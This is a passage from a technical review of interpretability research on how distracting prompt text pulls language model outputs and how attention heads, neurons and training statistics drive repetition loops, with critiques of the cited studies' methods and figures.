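Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to select about ten such heads per model, leaving out heads that the model also uses to retrieve helpful evidence. They then blocked these heads' attention to the context, from the final position only, on two sets of maths problems and two sets of questions about documents. In four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, this restored an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. The average for each task ranged from 48.5% to 63.3%, even though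 they used the same heads for every task. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve helpful evidence, restored only 30.5%.

This is good evidence that tasks share some of the heads behind distraction, and it connects those heads to accuracy as well as logits. But the intrusion heads do not seem to be the same as the entrainment heads. None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads was among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues published. Two unrelated sets would have about an even chance of not overlapping, so this result does not show that the model has a separate set of heads for each effect. But it does make it unlikely that both searches found the same small group. The lack of overlap also fits the earlier observation that random words took only a small share of the probability that the right answer lost.

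### From single words to whole sentences

Most answers are longer than one token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much a sentence in the prompt raises the probability that the model will give the same sentence as its reply. For example, they placed "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and scored "Paris is part of France." as the reply. For a context sentence c with L tokens and a question q, the score is

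E = (1/L) × Σ [log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)].

The program feeds the sentence to the model one token at a time and averages the increase in log-probability. This average, E, was 2.02 nats per token across three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each token therefore became about 7.5 times as probable (geometric mean), and a six-token sentence about 180,000 times as probable. The model may still be very unlikely to output the sentence, because almost any particular sentence starts with a tiny probability.

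This measure isolates entrainment less well than the test with random words. Once the scored reply has begun "Paris is", those words match the context, so a literal induction head can make "part" more likely, and the same applies to nearly every later token. A high E shows that the model would readily continue a sentence it has already begun to repeat, which is partly ordinary induction.

Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and checked whether the replies contained the right answer. They used true statements about another subject and false statements about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France."

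| Model | No context | True statement, other subject | False statement, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

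The base Llama model lost 57 points after a false statement, so the statement changed many answers that the model would otherwise have got right. The figures do not show how many of the wrong replies repeated the false statement. A base model may also write something other than an answer when a question follows a statement. This could explain why Gemma's base model did much worse after a true statement than after a false one.

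Instruction tuning made the answers more stable. Averaged over these two kinds of context and a third that repeated the model's own earlier answer, the loss of accuracy fell from 25.5 to 15.3 points in Gemma, from 31.9 to 9.5 in Llama and from 13.5 to 4.5 in Mistral. But E hardly changed from the base to the tuned models, going from 2.42 to 2.32 in Gemma, from 2.11 to 2.14 in Llama and from 1.67 to 1.48 in Mistral. The tuned models therefore had about the same tendency to repeat the sentence, but the repetition, or some other effect of the context, replaced the answer less often.

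Opinions in the prompt also affected models' replies. Liu and Chu asked 130 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and put a statement of opinion on a different question before each one. Replies that leaned towards support without context kept that leaning 82% of the time after a supporting statement and 73% after an opposing one. Replies that originally leaned towards opposition kept that leaning 64% of the time after an opposing statement and 55% after a supporting one. The direction of the statement therefore mattered, but many replies changed even when it matched their original leaning.

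### Less copying without many more right answers

To find the heads responsible, Liu and Chu trained a mask for each of 16 relations. They penalised a mask for leaving the context sentence more probable than the answer the model gives without context, for changing the model's output when there is no context, and for switching off many heads. The second penalty addresses a weakness of the search by Niu and colleagues, which did not account for how the model behaves without a distractor.

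They then defined a shared set for each model, containing the heads that at least 8 of the 16 masks switched off. These were 2 to 4% of the model's heads. The table gives averages over the six models. The context in the last column is a true statement about another subject.

| Heads switched off | E, in nats per token | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
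| Random | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Each relation's own set | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared set | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The relation-specific masks almost eliminated the increase in the sentence's probability, but they lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.8 points. The shared masks removed nearly half of the increase and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Zheng and Shi found the same trade-off between narrow and shared sets, using sets of equal size. The accuracy differences here are less certain, because the test apparently used only a tenth of 594 facts.

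Neither kind of mask restored many correct answers. In the intact models, the context lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. The relation-specific masks narrowed this gap to 8.6 points, but 6.8 points of the 8.2-point reduction came from lower accuracy without the context, and only 1.4 came from higher accuracy with it. If copying the sentence were the main reason for the wrong answers, removing nearly all of the copying should have raised accuracy with the context much more, unless the masks did a lot of other damage.

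The averages also hide large differences between models. The shared mask raised the tuned Llama model's accuracy with context from 77.7% to 82.2%, almost its accuracy without context. It raised the base Gemma model's accuracy with context only from 7.8% to 9.3%, compared with 61.5% without context before masking. Relation-specific masks reduced the Gemma model's E from 2.42 to 0.56 but raised its accuracy with context to only 9.5%, so the tendency that E measures does not explain most of that model's errors with context.

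The shared heads look weaker here than in Zheng and Shi, where the global set matched the subtype sets. The number of heads may explain much of the difference. In a model with 1,024 heads, 2 to 4% is about 20 to 40 heads, and the global set had only half its full effect when Zheng and Shi limited it to 40. The results of both studies contradict the claim that each relation has a separate set of entrainment heads, but are consistent with the weaker claim that a search on one relation finds heads that matter more for that relation than for others.

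### Opposite trends as models grow

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja and colleagues returned to single words and asked how entrainment changes with size. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion. Both are families of openly available models from 2023. For each kind of context, they fitted a power law to the increase in the distractor's logit:

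E(N) = a × N^b,

where N is the number of parameters. If b is negative, the pull weakens as models grow. Increasing N tenfold multiplies the pull by 10^b, which is 0.47 for b = −0.33 and 1.66 for b = 0.22.

The contexts in the table precede "The capital of Germany is". The middle columns give the average increase in the distractor's logit in Cerebras-GPT.

| Context | 111 million | 2.7 billion | 13 billion | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia |
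|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.46 | 2.30 | −0.330 | −0.258 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 4.54 | 3.90 | −0.135 | −0.089 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.67 | 4.61 | +0.091 | +0.078 |
| Random: "Telescope." | 0.82 | 1.76 | 1.97 | +0.217 | +0.156 |

The pull of false statements fell to about a quarter of its original size, while the pull of random words more than doubled. The exponents had the same signs in Pythia, where the pull of false statements fell from 4.85 to 2.06 logits and the pull of random words rose from 1.68 to 2.78. All four directions were the same in two separately trained families, which is good evidence that the pattern is not an accident of one training run.

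Kukreja and colleagues explain this pattern with two processes that both strengthen with model size. One copies whatever appeared in the context, and the other filters out content that conflicts with what the model has learned. A related or false statement has a meaning that the filter can act on, so the net pull falls as models grow. A random word gives the filter nothing to act on, so only the growth of copying is visible. This is a reasonable interpretation of the curves, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not look for either process inside the models. The results for irrelevant sentences also fit this explanation less well, since "Dolphins are mammals" has a clear meaning. The filter would have to respond to a conflict with the question rather than to meaning in general.

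The power laws also call for caution because each Cerebras-GPT curve has only seven points, and most of the change happens in the smaller models. Between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, the fitted exponent for false statements implies a 40% fall in their pull, but the measured fall was about 6%. For random words, the fitted exponent implies a rise of about 41%, but the measured rise was 12%. The Pythia results do not flatten in the same way, but extending the Cerebras-GPT curves to much larger models would still be unsafe.

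The pull of false statements also falls with model size partly because the false answer's logit is higher to begin with in larger models. Without any context, its average logit rose from 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 6.19 in the largest. With the false statement present, it fell from 13.35 to 8.49. The false statement therefore raised the logit by 7.4 less in the largest model than in the smallest, and about a third of that difference came from the higher starting point. Kukreja and colleagues report that the distractors' logits without context showed no consistent trend with size. That does not match their own figures for false statements, which a power law fits with an R² of about 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

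Random words pulled more strongly on larger models, but did not bring them closer to giving a wrong answer. After a random word, the right answer led it by an average of 5.54 logits in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 8.24 in the largest. The largest model raised the random word's logit more, but its stronger preference for the right answer more than made up for this. False statements were a bigger problem. After one, the false answer led the right one by an average of 5.53 logits in the smallest model and 0.95 in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The right answer led only in the 13-billion-parameter model, by 1.03.

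### Why the size results conflict

Liu and Chu compared 20 models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and concluded that entrainment decreases with size. For survey opinions, E fell from 3.91 nats per token in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. It also fell for true statements about another subject, but rose slightly for false statements about the queried subject.

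The studies agree about true statements on another subject, such as "The capital of France is Paris" before a question about Germany. Niu and colleagues said their findings did not differ between smaller and larger models, but their averages for Llama-2 show the same pattern as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, the pull of related statements fell from 4.10 to 3.63 logits, while that of irrelevant statements rose from 3.05 to 3.84 and that of random words from 1.89 to 3.91. Two models cannot establish a trend, but these results fit the split that Kukreja and colleagues found better than a general absence of size effects.

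The disagreement about false statements may come largely from what each study measured. Kukreja and colleagues looked only at the false answer, "Munich". Liu and Chu averaged over every token of the false sentence, and in "Tokyo is part of France" only the last word conflicts with what the model learned in training. A larger model could be less likely to repeat "France" but more likely to repeat "Tokyo is part of", and the average could still rise.

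Log-probabilities also have an upper limit, which logits lack. If a model gives a token a 5% probability without context, the context can raise its log-probability by at most 3.0 nats. If a larger model already gives it 10%, the maximum is 2.3. Larger models generally predict ordinary text better, so E has less room to grow for true sentences. They should also give false sentences a lower probability without context, which leaves E more room to grow. This could produce both trends in E without any change in the strength of copying. Logits have a different problem, since a rise in one token's logit has little effect on its probability if the logits of competing tokens rise equally.

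Liu and Chu also found that an opinion in the prompt raised the probability of other opinion statements that did not appear in it, and that this effect was stronger in larger models. They suggest that small models rely more on repeating tokens and large ones more on the topic or style of the context. Like the two-process explanation, this suggestion is based on the models' outputs, not on an examination of their components.

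Resistance to false statements grows with model size in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, but this pattern does not extend to every model family or every kind of misleading text. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measures how often models follow a belief that someone expresses in the prompt. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models tended to do so less often, while instruction-tuned Qwen3 models did so often at every size, except with one type of wording. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that among Qwen3 base models, resistance to misleading context declined overall as size increased, mainly because of demonstrations. This matches the tendency of larger Qwen3 models to follow flipped labels.

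The word "counterfactual" has two meanings in this research. Niu and colleagues used it for a false statement about another subject, which gives the model no reason to change its answer. In the two studies of model size, the false statement is about the subject of the question. After "The capital of Germany is Munich", a model might answer "Munich" because copying heads raise the score of a recent word, or because it treats the statement as information it should use. Users often supply facts that a model lacks or has learned wrongly, so they sometimes want it to use what the prompt says.

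If the pull of "Munich" weakens as models grow, the reason may be that larger models rely more on their own knowledge, while their copying heads stay the same. A prompt that denies the claim would help separate this explanation from a change in copying. After "The capital of Germany is not Munich", copying should still raise the score of "Munich", while treating the statement as true should lower it.

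## Repetition loops and the attention heads blamed for them

The failures described so far came from misleading text in the prompt. A model can also fail because of text it has generated itself, repeating a sentence until it reaches its length limit. Induction heads are an obvious possible cause because they respond to repeated text, but there is little direct evidence that they cause these loops. In one small experiment, removing them made a model repeat itself more.

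### Why one repeat leads to another

Suppose a model has written "I love oranges." and has just written "I love" again. An induction head attends to the word that followed the first "love" and raises the score of "oranges". If the model then writes "oranges", the head will have two matches to attend to the next time "I love" comes up. Each repeat adds another match because the model's output becomes part of its input.

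When an induction head has no match, its attention goes to the first token of the text. Each extra match draws some of that attention away, which should strengthen the copying. The gains shrink with each match because less attention is left on the first token.

To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose each match gets half as much attention as the first token, all other tokens get none, and a head attending only to the matches would add 6 logits to the repeated token. With n earlier copies, the matches get n/(n + 2) of the attention and add 6n/(n + 2) logits.

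| Earlier copies | Logits added (invented) | Probability of a token that starts at 5% | Probability of a token that starts at 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 65% | 93% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 78% | 96% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 88% | 98% |

*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. The token that starts at 27% becomes the most probable after a single earlier copy, and each cycle after that makes the loop harder to leave. The token that starts at 5% only reaches 27% after one copy. If one other token has most of the remaining probability, greedy decoding picks that token and the loop never begins.

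Random sampling makes a loop easier to escape, because one different token can break the pattern. If each token of a ten-token sentence has an 88% chance of being repeated, the model repeats the whole sentence only 28% of the time. At 98% per token, it repeats the sentence more than 80% of the time.

### The measured effect

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this self-reinforcement in a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

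When sentences were repeated once, more than 90% of their tokens became more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. Sentences that started out more probable rose in probability faster and became very probable after only a few copies. This helps to explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, since it produces sentences to which the model already assigns high probability. People rarely repeat sentences this way, and only about 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia collection repeat the one before.

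The random strings are the experiment's clearest evidence of copying. They have no meaning or topic that could make their tokens more likely the second time, so the increase must come from the repetition itself. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of tokens that had both gained probability and become the model's first choice. This share rose with the number of copies too, so copying increasingly determined what greedy decoding would output.

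They argued that the model learns a shortcut, copying the next word when it recognises the words before it. Induction heads do this, but they did not look at individual heads. Their curves rise and then level off, which fits the simple attention model in the table, though many other mechanisms would give the same shape.

Real induction heads are also less uniform than the ones in the table. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that the induction heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B use different strategies when there are several matches, and that these strategies depend on the context. In an exact loop, it hardly matters which match a head attends to, because the same token follows every match. It matters more at the start of a loop, when the earlier text may contain several continuations and only some lead back into the loop.

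Xu and colleagues went on to train the tendency away. They made artificial texts that repeat one sentence and added a penalty to the ordinary training objective. If Pₙ is a token's probability in the nth repeat, the penalty is

−log(1 − |Pₙ − λ × Pₙ₋₁|),

which is smallest when Pₙ equals λ × Pₙ₋₁. With λ set to 0.5, for example, the model learns to halve the token's probability at every repeat. The trained model repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Self-reinforcement is therefore not an unavoidable cost of good prediction, although the result doesn't show which components changed.

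### Loops with and without examples to copy

A model can loop because its prompt sets a pattern of copying, or it can drift into a loop while continuing ordinary text. The outputs look the same, but the causes may differ. To compare them, researchers gave Pythia-1.4B prompts that explicitly called for copying, as well as about 16,000 passages to continue from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data. The copying prompts always produced loops, while the ordinary passages did so 82.5% of the time, with cycles averaging about 25 tokens.

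With the copying prompts, the model's confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. This rise is roughly what we should expect if induction heads cause the loop, since they have little to match until a pattern has appeared. A small number of attention heads, which specialised gradually during training, were responsible for most of the copying.

In the natural loops, by contrast, the model was confident from the early cycles, and many heads across the network were active, with no clear circuit among them. The model attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. Natural looping also appeared early in training, which is a problem for any theory that looping requires specialised copying heads. The researchers suggested that the model falls back on repetition when it cannot retrieve anything relevant from its context.

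*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* gives some independent support for the early timing. It describes small transformers that learn algorithmic tasks abruptly after a long period without visible progress. During that period, their outputs were strongly repetitive while the useful attention patterns were still forming. Repetition evidently doesn't require a model to have learned where to attend. But these were mostly shallow networks trained on artificial tasks, so the similarity to Pythia may be superficial.

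The two kinds of loop are not completely separate. In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the same two heads dominated in both conditions, and their activity jumped at the second cycle. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two conditions became more alike in later cycles, when confidence was high in both. A natural loop could therefore begin with little help from induction heads and come to depend on them later, because the model's own output by then contains repeated text for them to copy.

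The researchers also tried to disrupt the loops with *top-p sampling*, which draws the next token from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. When p was below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained loops, but the repeated text was often different. Its overlap with the loop from greedy decoding, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.5 for copying prompts and below 0.25 for natural ones. When the prompt already included several cycles, copying prompts led to the same cycle even at high values of p, while the natural loops continued to vary.

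The changes at low p probably happened before the loop had formed. If p is 0.4 and the most probable token has a probability of 60%, top-p sampling can choose only that token, just as greedy decoding would, so it could not break a loop in which the model was confident of every token. The sampling must have changed a token where the model was unsure, and the model then fell into another loop. The result with several cycles in the prompt is more informative, because if loops continued only by matching earlier text, several identical copies should have made the natural loops as stable as the others.

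This evidence consists of probabilities, head activity and the response to sampling, and none of it comes from removing heads. It therefore shows which heads are active in a loop, but not whether the loop depends on them. In the copying condition, some of the active heads even counteracted the repetition, and did so more strongly as it continued.

Size made less difference than the researchers implied when they described repetition as more common in small models. The 70-million-parameter model looped on 98.9% of natural prompts, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model looped on 83.1%, about the same as the model with 1.4 billion. All three are base models that predate current systems, and they were tested with greedy decoding, which makes loops most likely.

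### A withdrawn claim about induction heads

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the boldest case against induction heads in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. As the requested number rose, the models increasingly overshot it, sometimes until they ran out of space. They claimed that induction heads come to dominate the logits in such loops and crowd out the other heads, an effect they called "toxicity". They withdrew the paper on 2 December 2025, so it cannot count as evidence here.

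The argument also has weaknesses of its own. Wang and colleagues gave each head a score for how far its output, taken from a run with a copyable pattern, restored the copied token's logit in a run where that pattern was broken. They called the top 2% of heads induction heads. Toxicity occurs when these heads account for at least 65% of the total score of all heads:

τ = (sum of |score| over the selected heads) / (sum of |score| over all heads).

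Heads selected because they matter for copying will probably have a large share of the total whenever the model copies, so a high τ would not show that they had suppressed anything. The paper's informal proof that toxicity sustains itself assumes a self-reinforcing cycle. The prompts also asked for repetition, so the experiment tested loops that a user had requested, which may work differently from loops that arise naturally.

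### Removing induction heads from GPT-2

A small independent project on GPT-2, written up as a blog post, found the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Given the prompt "The capital of India is", the original model's first choice for the next word was "home". After its induction heads were removed, its first choice was "India", a word already in the prompt.

The project then measured repetition more systematically by counting repeated tokens within windows of 20. Removing the top six induction heads raised this local repetition rate by 0.31 on average, while removing randomly chosen heads of other kinds lowered it by 0.02. If the rate is a proportion of the window, the increase means about six more repeated tokens per window. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), though the repetition was weaker.

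To confirm the cause, the project put the original activations back into the altered model and reported a recovery rate of 0.965. This figure adds very little evidence, because restoring the removed heads' outputs makes the model almost the same as the original, so its repetition must return almost to the original level. The check would have given a high recovery rate for any group of heads whose removal changed the output. The comparison with random heads is much better evidence that the choice of heads mattered.

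Even so, the rate responds more to words that recur close together, as in a sentence that keeps returning to "the" or "India", than to long loops. Pythia's natural cycles averaged about 25 tokens, and a 20-token window is too short to contain a whole cycle of that length and the start of the next. GPT-2 could therefore repeat nearby words more often while becoming less able to repeat a long sentence exactly.

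Repetition also depended on how many heads were removed, peaking at about four and then declining. The project attributes the decline to further damage making the output too random to contain any pattern, including repetition. That is plausible, but the increase with six heads may then also have been a sign of general damage. A small model depends heavily on its induction heads, so removing random heads may be too mild a comparison. A better control would remove other heads whose removal raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount.

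The result is consistent with the finding of Bajaj and colleagues that removing induction heads made models less likely to continue a shuffled list in its earlier order. In their test, models could base the prediction only on an exact earlier sequence. GPT-2's prompt, however, ends in "is", which does not occur earlier, so literal induction would not lead GPT-2 to choose "India".

### Heads that suppress copying

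Some attention heads do the reverse of copying. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that find an earlier match, as induction heads do, but lower the score of the token that followed it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in detail, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero).

Their main example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The head works in three steps.

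1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 detects that prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" and every other word relatively more probable.

L10H7 becomes active when the model is about to output a word that has already appeared. Unlike an induction head, it does not have to find a repeated prefix. In a simplified test based on the model's weights, for 84.7% of the words in the vocabulary, attending to the word made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. For 95.7% of words, a strong prediction of the word made the head attend to it more than to any other.

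To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this account covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else. They let the head read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only allowed it to lower those tokens' scores. They then compared the resulting change in the model's output, D₁, with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether, D₂:

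share explained = 1 − D₁/D₂ = 76.9%.

Many other late heads also scored above 50% on tests of this kind, though L10H7 scored the highest. In a stricter test, where the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the model was predicting each earlier word, the share was 25%. It rose to 61% after the researchers allowed for related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted a correction for each token. Copy suppression seems to be the head's main function, but the rule that triggers it is more complicated than the three steps.

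L10H7, which suppresses earlier words, improves GPT-2's predictions on average but makes them worse almost as often as it makes them better. Half of the total benefit comes from 5% of the predictions. The head also makes the model less confident overall. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether it formed in training to limit overconfidence, to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or for some other reason.

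The heads that counteracted repetition in Pythia may be doing something similar. As copying makes the next word in a loop more certain, a suppressing head receives a stronger signal. GPT-2 still gets stuck in loops despite L10H7, which only lowers the repeated word's score without ruling it out.

### Could GPT-2 have lost its suppression?

Copy suppression could explain GPT-2's increased repetition, but only if the project removed suppressing heads along with the true induction heads. Suppose copying heads add 5 logits to a word and a suppressing head subtracts 2, for a net gain of 3. If we remove only the copying heads, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, and the gain falls to 0. This drop of 3 is smaller than the 5 logits the copying heads added, but repetition still falls. Removing the suppressing head while leaving some of the copying intact would make repetition rise.

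McDougall and colleagues found that removing copying heads from GPT-2 Small reduced its performance less than expected. In their test, a sentence introduces John and Mary and stops as Mary is handing something over, so the next word should be "John". Three heads copy that name to the output, and two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, partly oppose them. When the researchers removed the three copying heads, the two suppressing heads suppressed the name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later components. Some of the rest came from backup heads that began to copy the name themselves.

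A search for induction heads could easily select L10H7 by mistake, because the prefix-matching score measures only attention. On repeated random tokens, the earlier layers predict the token that followed last time, so L10H7 attends to that token just as an induction head would, but then lowers the token's logit. It did this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats a high prefix-matching score alone as a reliable sign of an induction head, which would not distinguish induction heads from heads like L10H7.

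The change from "home" to "India" also fits. If GPT-2's other components were already promoting "India" because it was in the prompt, L10H7 is the kind of head that would have suppressed it.

Other results from the project fit this explanation less well. For most heads, including induction heads, removing one at a time did not significantly change repetition. If the loss of L10H7 were responsible, removing it alone should have had a visible effect, unless L11H10 made up for it. McDougall and colleagues found that L11H10 often does so, because a word that L10H7 has not suppressed is still there for L11H10 to suppress. In that case, both heads would probably have to be among the six for the explanation to hold.

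The change in the model's uncertainty counts somewhat against lost suppression as the main cause. L10H7 and L11H10 spread probability over more words, so removing them should lower the output's entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread. When the project removed its six induction heads together, entropy rose slightly, as it tends to when ordinary heads are removed. The six could have included both kinds, with the ordinary heads having the larger effect.

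The fallback explanation for Pythia's natural loops may fit better. Induction heads help a model find relevant material in its context. Without them, GPT-2 has less relevant information to predict from, and it may return to common words or to the most prominent word in the prompt. If so, induction heads sustain loops that depend on exact copying, but also help prevent the repetition that occurs when a model lacks a better prediction. This would explain both the rise in local repetition and the slight rise in entropy, though the project did not test it.

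Two further ablations would help decide between the explanations. The first would remove only L10H7 and L11H10, and the second would remove only the induction heads that raise the score of the token they attend to. If repetition rose only after the first, lost suppression would be the likely cause. A rise after the second would mean that GPT-2 repeats itself more even after losing heads that copy.

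## Repetition loops traced to neurons and training text

Attention heads may not be the only components behind loops. Some researchers have found neurons that become more active when a text starts to repeat. Others look for the cause in the training text, where words and phrases often recur.

### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, searched for such neurons in four models of roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model. A text qualified if the same ten tokens appeared three times, at equal intervals, within 100 tokens. For each neuron n, they calculated

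Δₙ = (average activation over the 30 tokens after the repetition began) − (average activation over the 30 tokens before it).

They defined the start of the repetition as the second appearance of the repeated sequence, and called the neurons with the largest Δ *repetition neurons*. Only a few neurons had a very high Δ. The last layer of every model had the most repetition neurons, and there was a second, smaller peak in the middle layers.

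A neuron with a high Δ may only be responding to the model's growing confidence, not causing the loop. To test this, Hiraoka and Inui set these neurons' activations to zero from the start of the repetition in 100 new looping texts. This reduced the number of texts that still looped by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, which was more than zeroing random neurons did. They concluded that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem.

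They also tried the reverse, adding 1.0 to the neurons' activations partway through texts that did not loop. More of the texts then looped. In one case, Gemma-2B finished its current sentence about kitchen sinks and then began copying sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying earlier text and not just any easy token. But adding 1.0 to random neurons also produced many loops, though fewer. Disturbing a model apparently tends to make it repeat itself, which makes it more plausible that general damage contributed to GPT-2's extra repetition after it lost its induction heads.

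Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers of these neurons with those of induction heads, which they identified by attention to the next repeated token in the looping texts. In Gemma-2B, both peaked at the same two depths. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, they did not align strongly, although some early peaks matched those of heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Hiraoka and Inui do not explain why the models differ.

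Comparing the layers where induction heads and repetition neurons occur is a poor test of whether the heads drive the neurons, because a head's output can affect neurons many layers later. Even in Gemma-2B, induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. Pythia and LLaMA could have the same connection across more layers.

### Removing neurons and heads from the same model

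In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui removed repetition neurons and induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B. They measured in-context learning with five artificial tasks that required the model to label sequences that follow a pattern, such as XHXH, as "Foo" and others as "Bar". Recall is the share of sequences in a class that the model labels correctly. The recall figures below are averages over the five tasks with ten demonstrations, in percentage points.

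| Removed | Change in recall on sequences with the pattern | Effect on looping texts |
|---|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons, first fifth of the layers | −0.7 | negligible |
| 250 repetition neurons, middle fifth | −3.9 | fewer loops |
| 250 repetition neurons, last fifth | −52.9 | up to 40% fewer loops |
| Top 3% of induction heads | −69.1 | sharply fewer loops |

Doan and colleagues recommend removing the middle neurons, which seems the best way to reduce loops without losing the model's ability to learn from examples.

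The large losses in the last two rows overstate the damage to in-context learning. Without the induction heads, recall on sequences *without* the pattern rose by an average of 18.5 points, so part of the change was a shift towards answering "Bar". Since the two classes were the same size, this works out to a fall of about 25 points in overall accuracy. With five demonstrations, overall accuracy fell by only about 12 points.

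Removing the late neurons and the induction heads together lowered recall on the pattern by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer a cascade, in which the heads detect a repeated structure and then activate the neurons that enforce it. The result doesn't fit a strict cascade very well. If the neurons only passed on what these heads detect, removing both should have lowered recall no more than removing the heads alone. Either the neurons have other sources of information or the top 3% of heads did not include every head that feeds them. Recording the neurons' activity with the heads removed would be a more direct test. Doan and colleagues measured only recall after the joint removal, so its effect on loops is unknown.

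Removing the induction heads reduced the number of loops, whereas the GPT-2 project found more local repetition after a similar removal. The selection of texts helps to explain the difference. All 100 texts in the sample looped before the intervention, so the number of loops could fall but could not rise above its starting level. Removing random heads also reduced the number of loops. The sharp drop at 3% is still evidence that induction heads help to sustain loops in this model, but the number rose again when the researchers removed more heads.

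In a translation test without demonstrations, removing the late neurons lowered BLEU (a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation) by 12.0 points for Czech, 6.7 for German and 5.8 for Chinese. The share of distinct word pairs in the translations also fell, by up to 0.07, which usually means more repetition, although longer outputs can have the same effect. Removing the middle neurons changed BLEU by less than a point. Doan and colleagues say this removal also reduced repetition in the translations, but the share of distinct word pairs fell slightly in all six comparisons.

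### Features that make a model repeat itself

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used *sparse autoencoders* in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. The researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream.

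They first used prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" to find the layers that contribute most to repeating the last word. They then strengthened each feature in those layers in turn, asked the model questions, and scored the answers for repeated words. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the score was at least 0.4.

On questions that ask for lists, strengthening all the repetition features in layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B raised the average score from 0.28 to 0.62, while strengthening other features left it at 0.29. This comparison is partly circular, because Yao and colleagues had sorted the features by whether strengthening them produced repetition. Switching the repetition features off, a more independent test, lowered the score to 0.19 on the list questions, but only from 0.19 to 0.17 on ordinary factual questions, where there was little repetition to remove.

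It is less clear that these features are related to copying. Those found for more than one set of questions concerned names, times and mathematics. A model with a strong bias towards names will write many names and repeat some of them, without retrieving anything from the earlier text. The score also counts single words, so it cannot distinguish text that stays on one subject from an exact loop. To identify a copying feature, researchers would need to check whether its effect on a word depends on that word having appeared before.

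### What the training text teaches

An older line of research explains loops without reference to any component. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, started from a simplified model that chooses each word using only the word before it. Let B be the table of probabilities that one word follows another, n the number of words in the vocabulary, and ζ the share of entries in B that are above zero, so that ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Their measure of repetition is

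R = Σ tr(B²ᵏ)/(ζn)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

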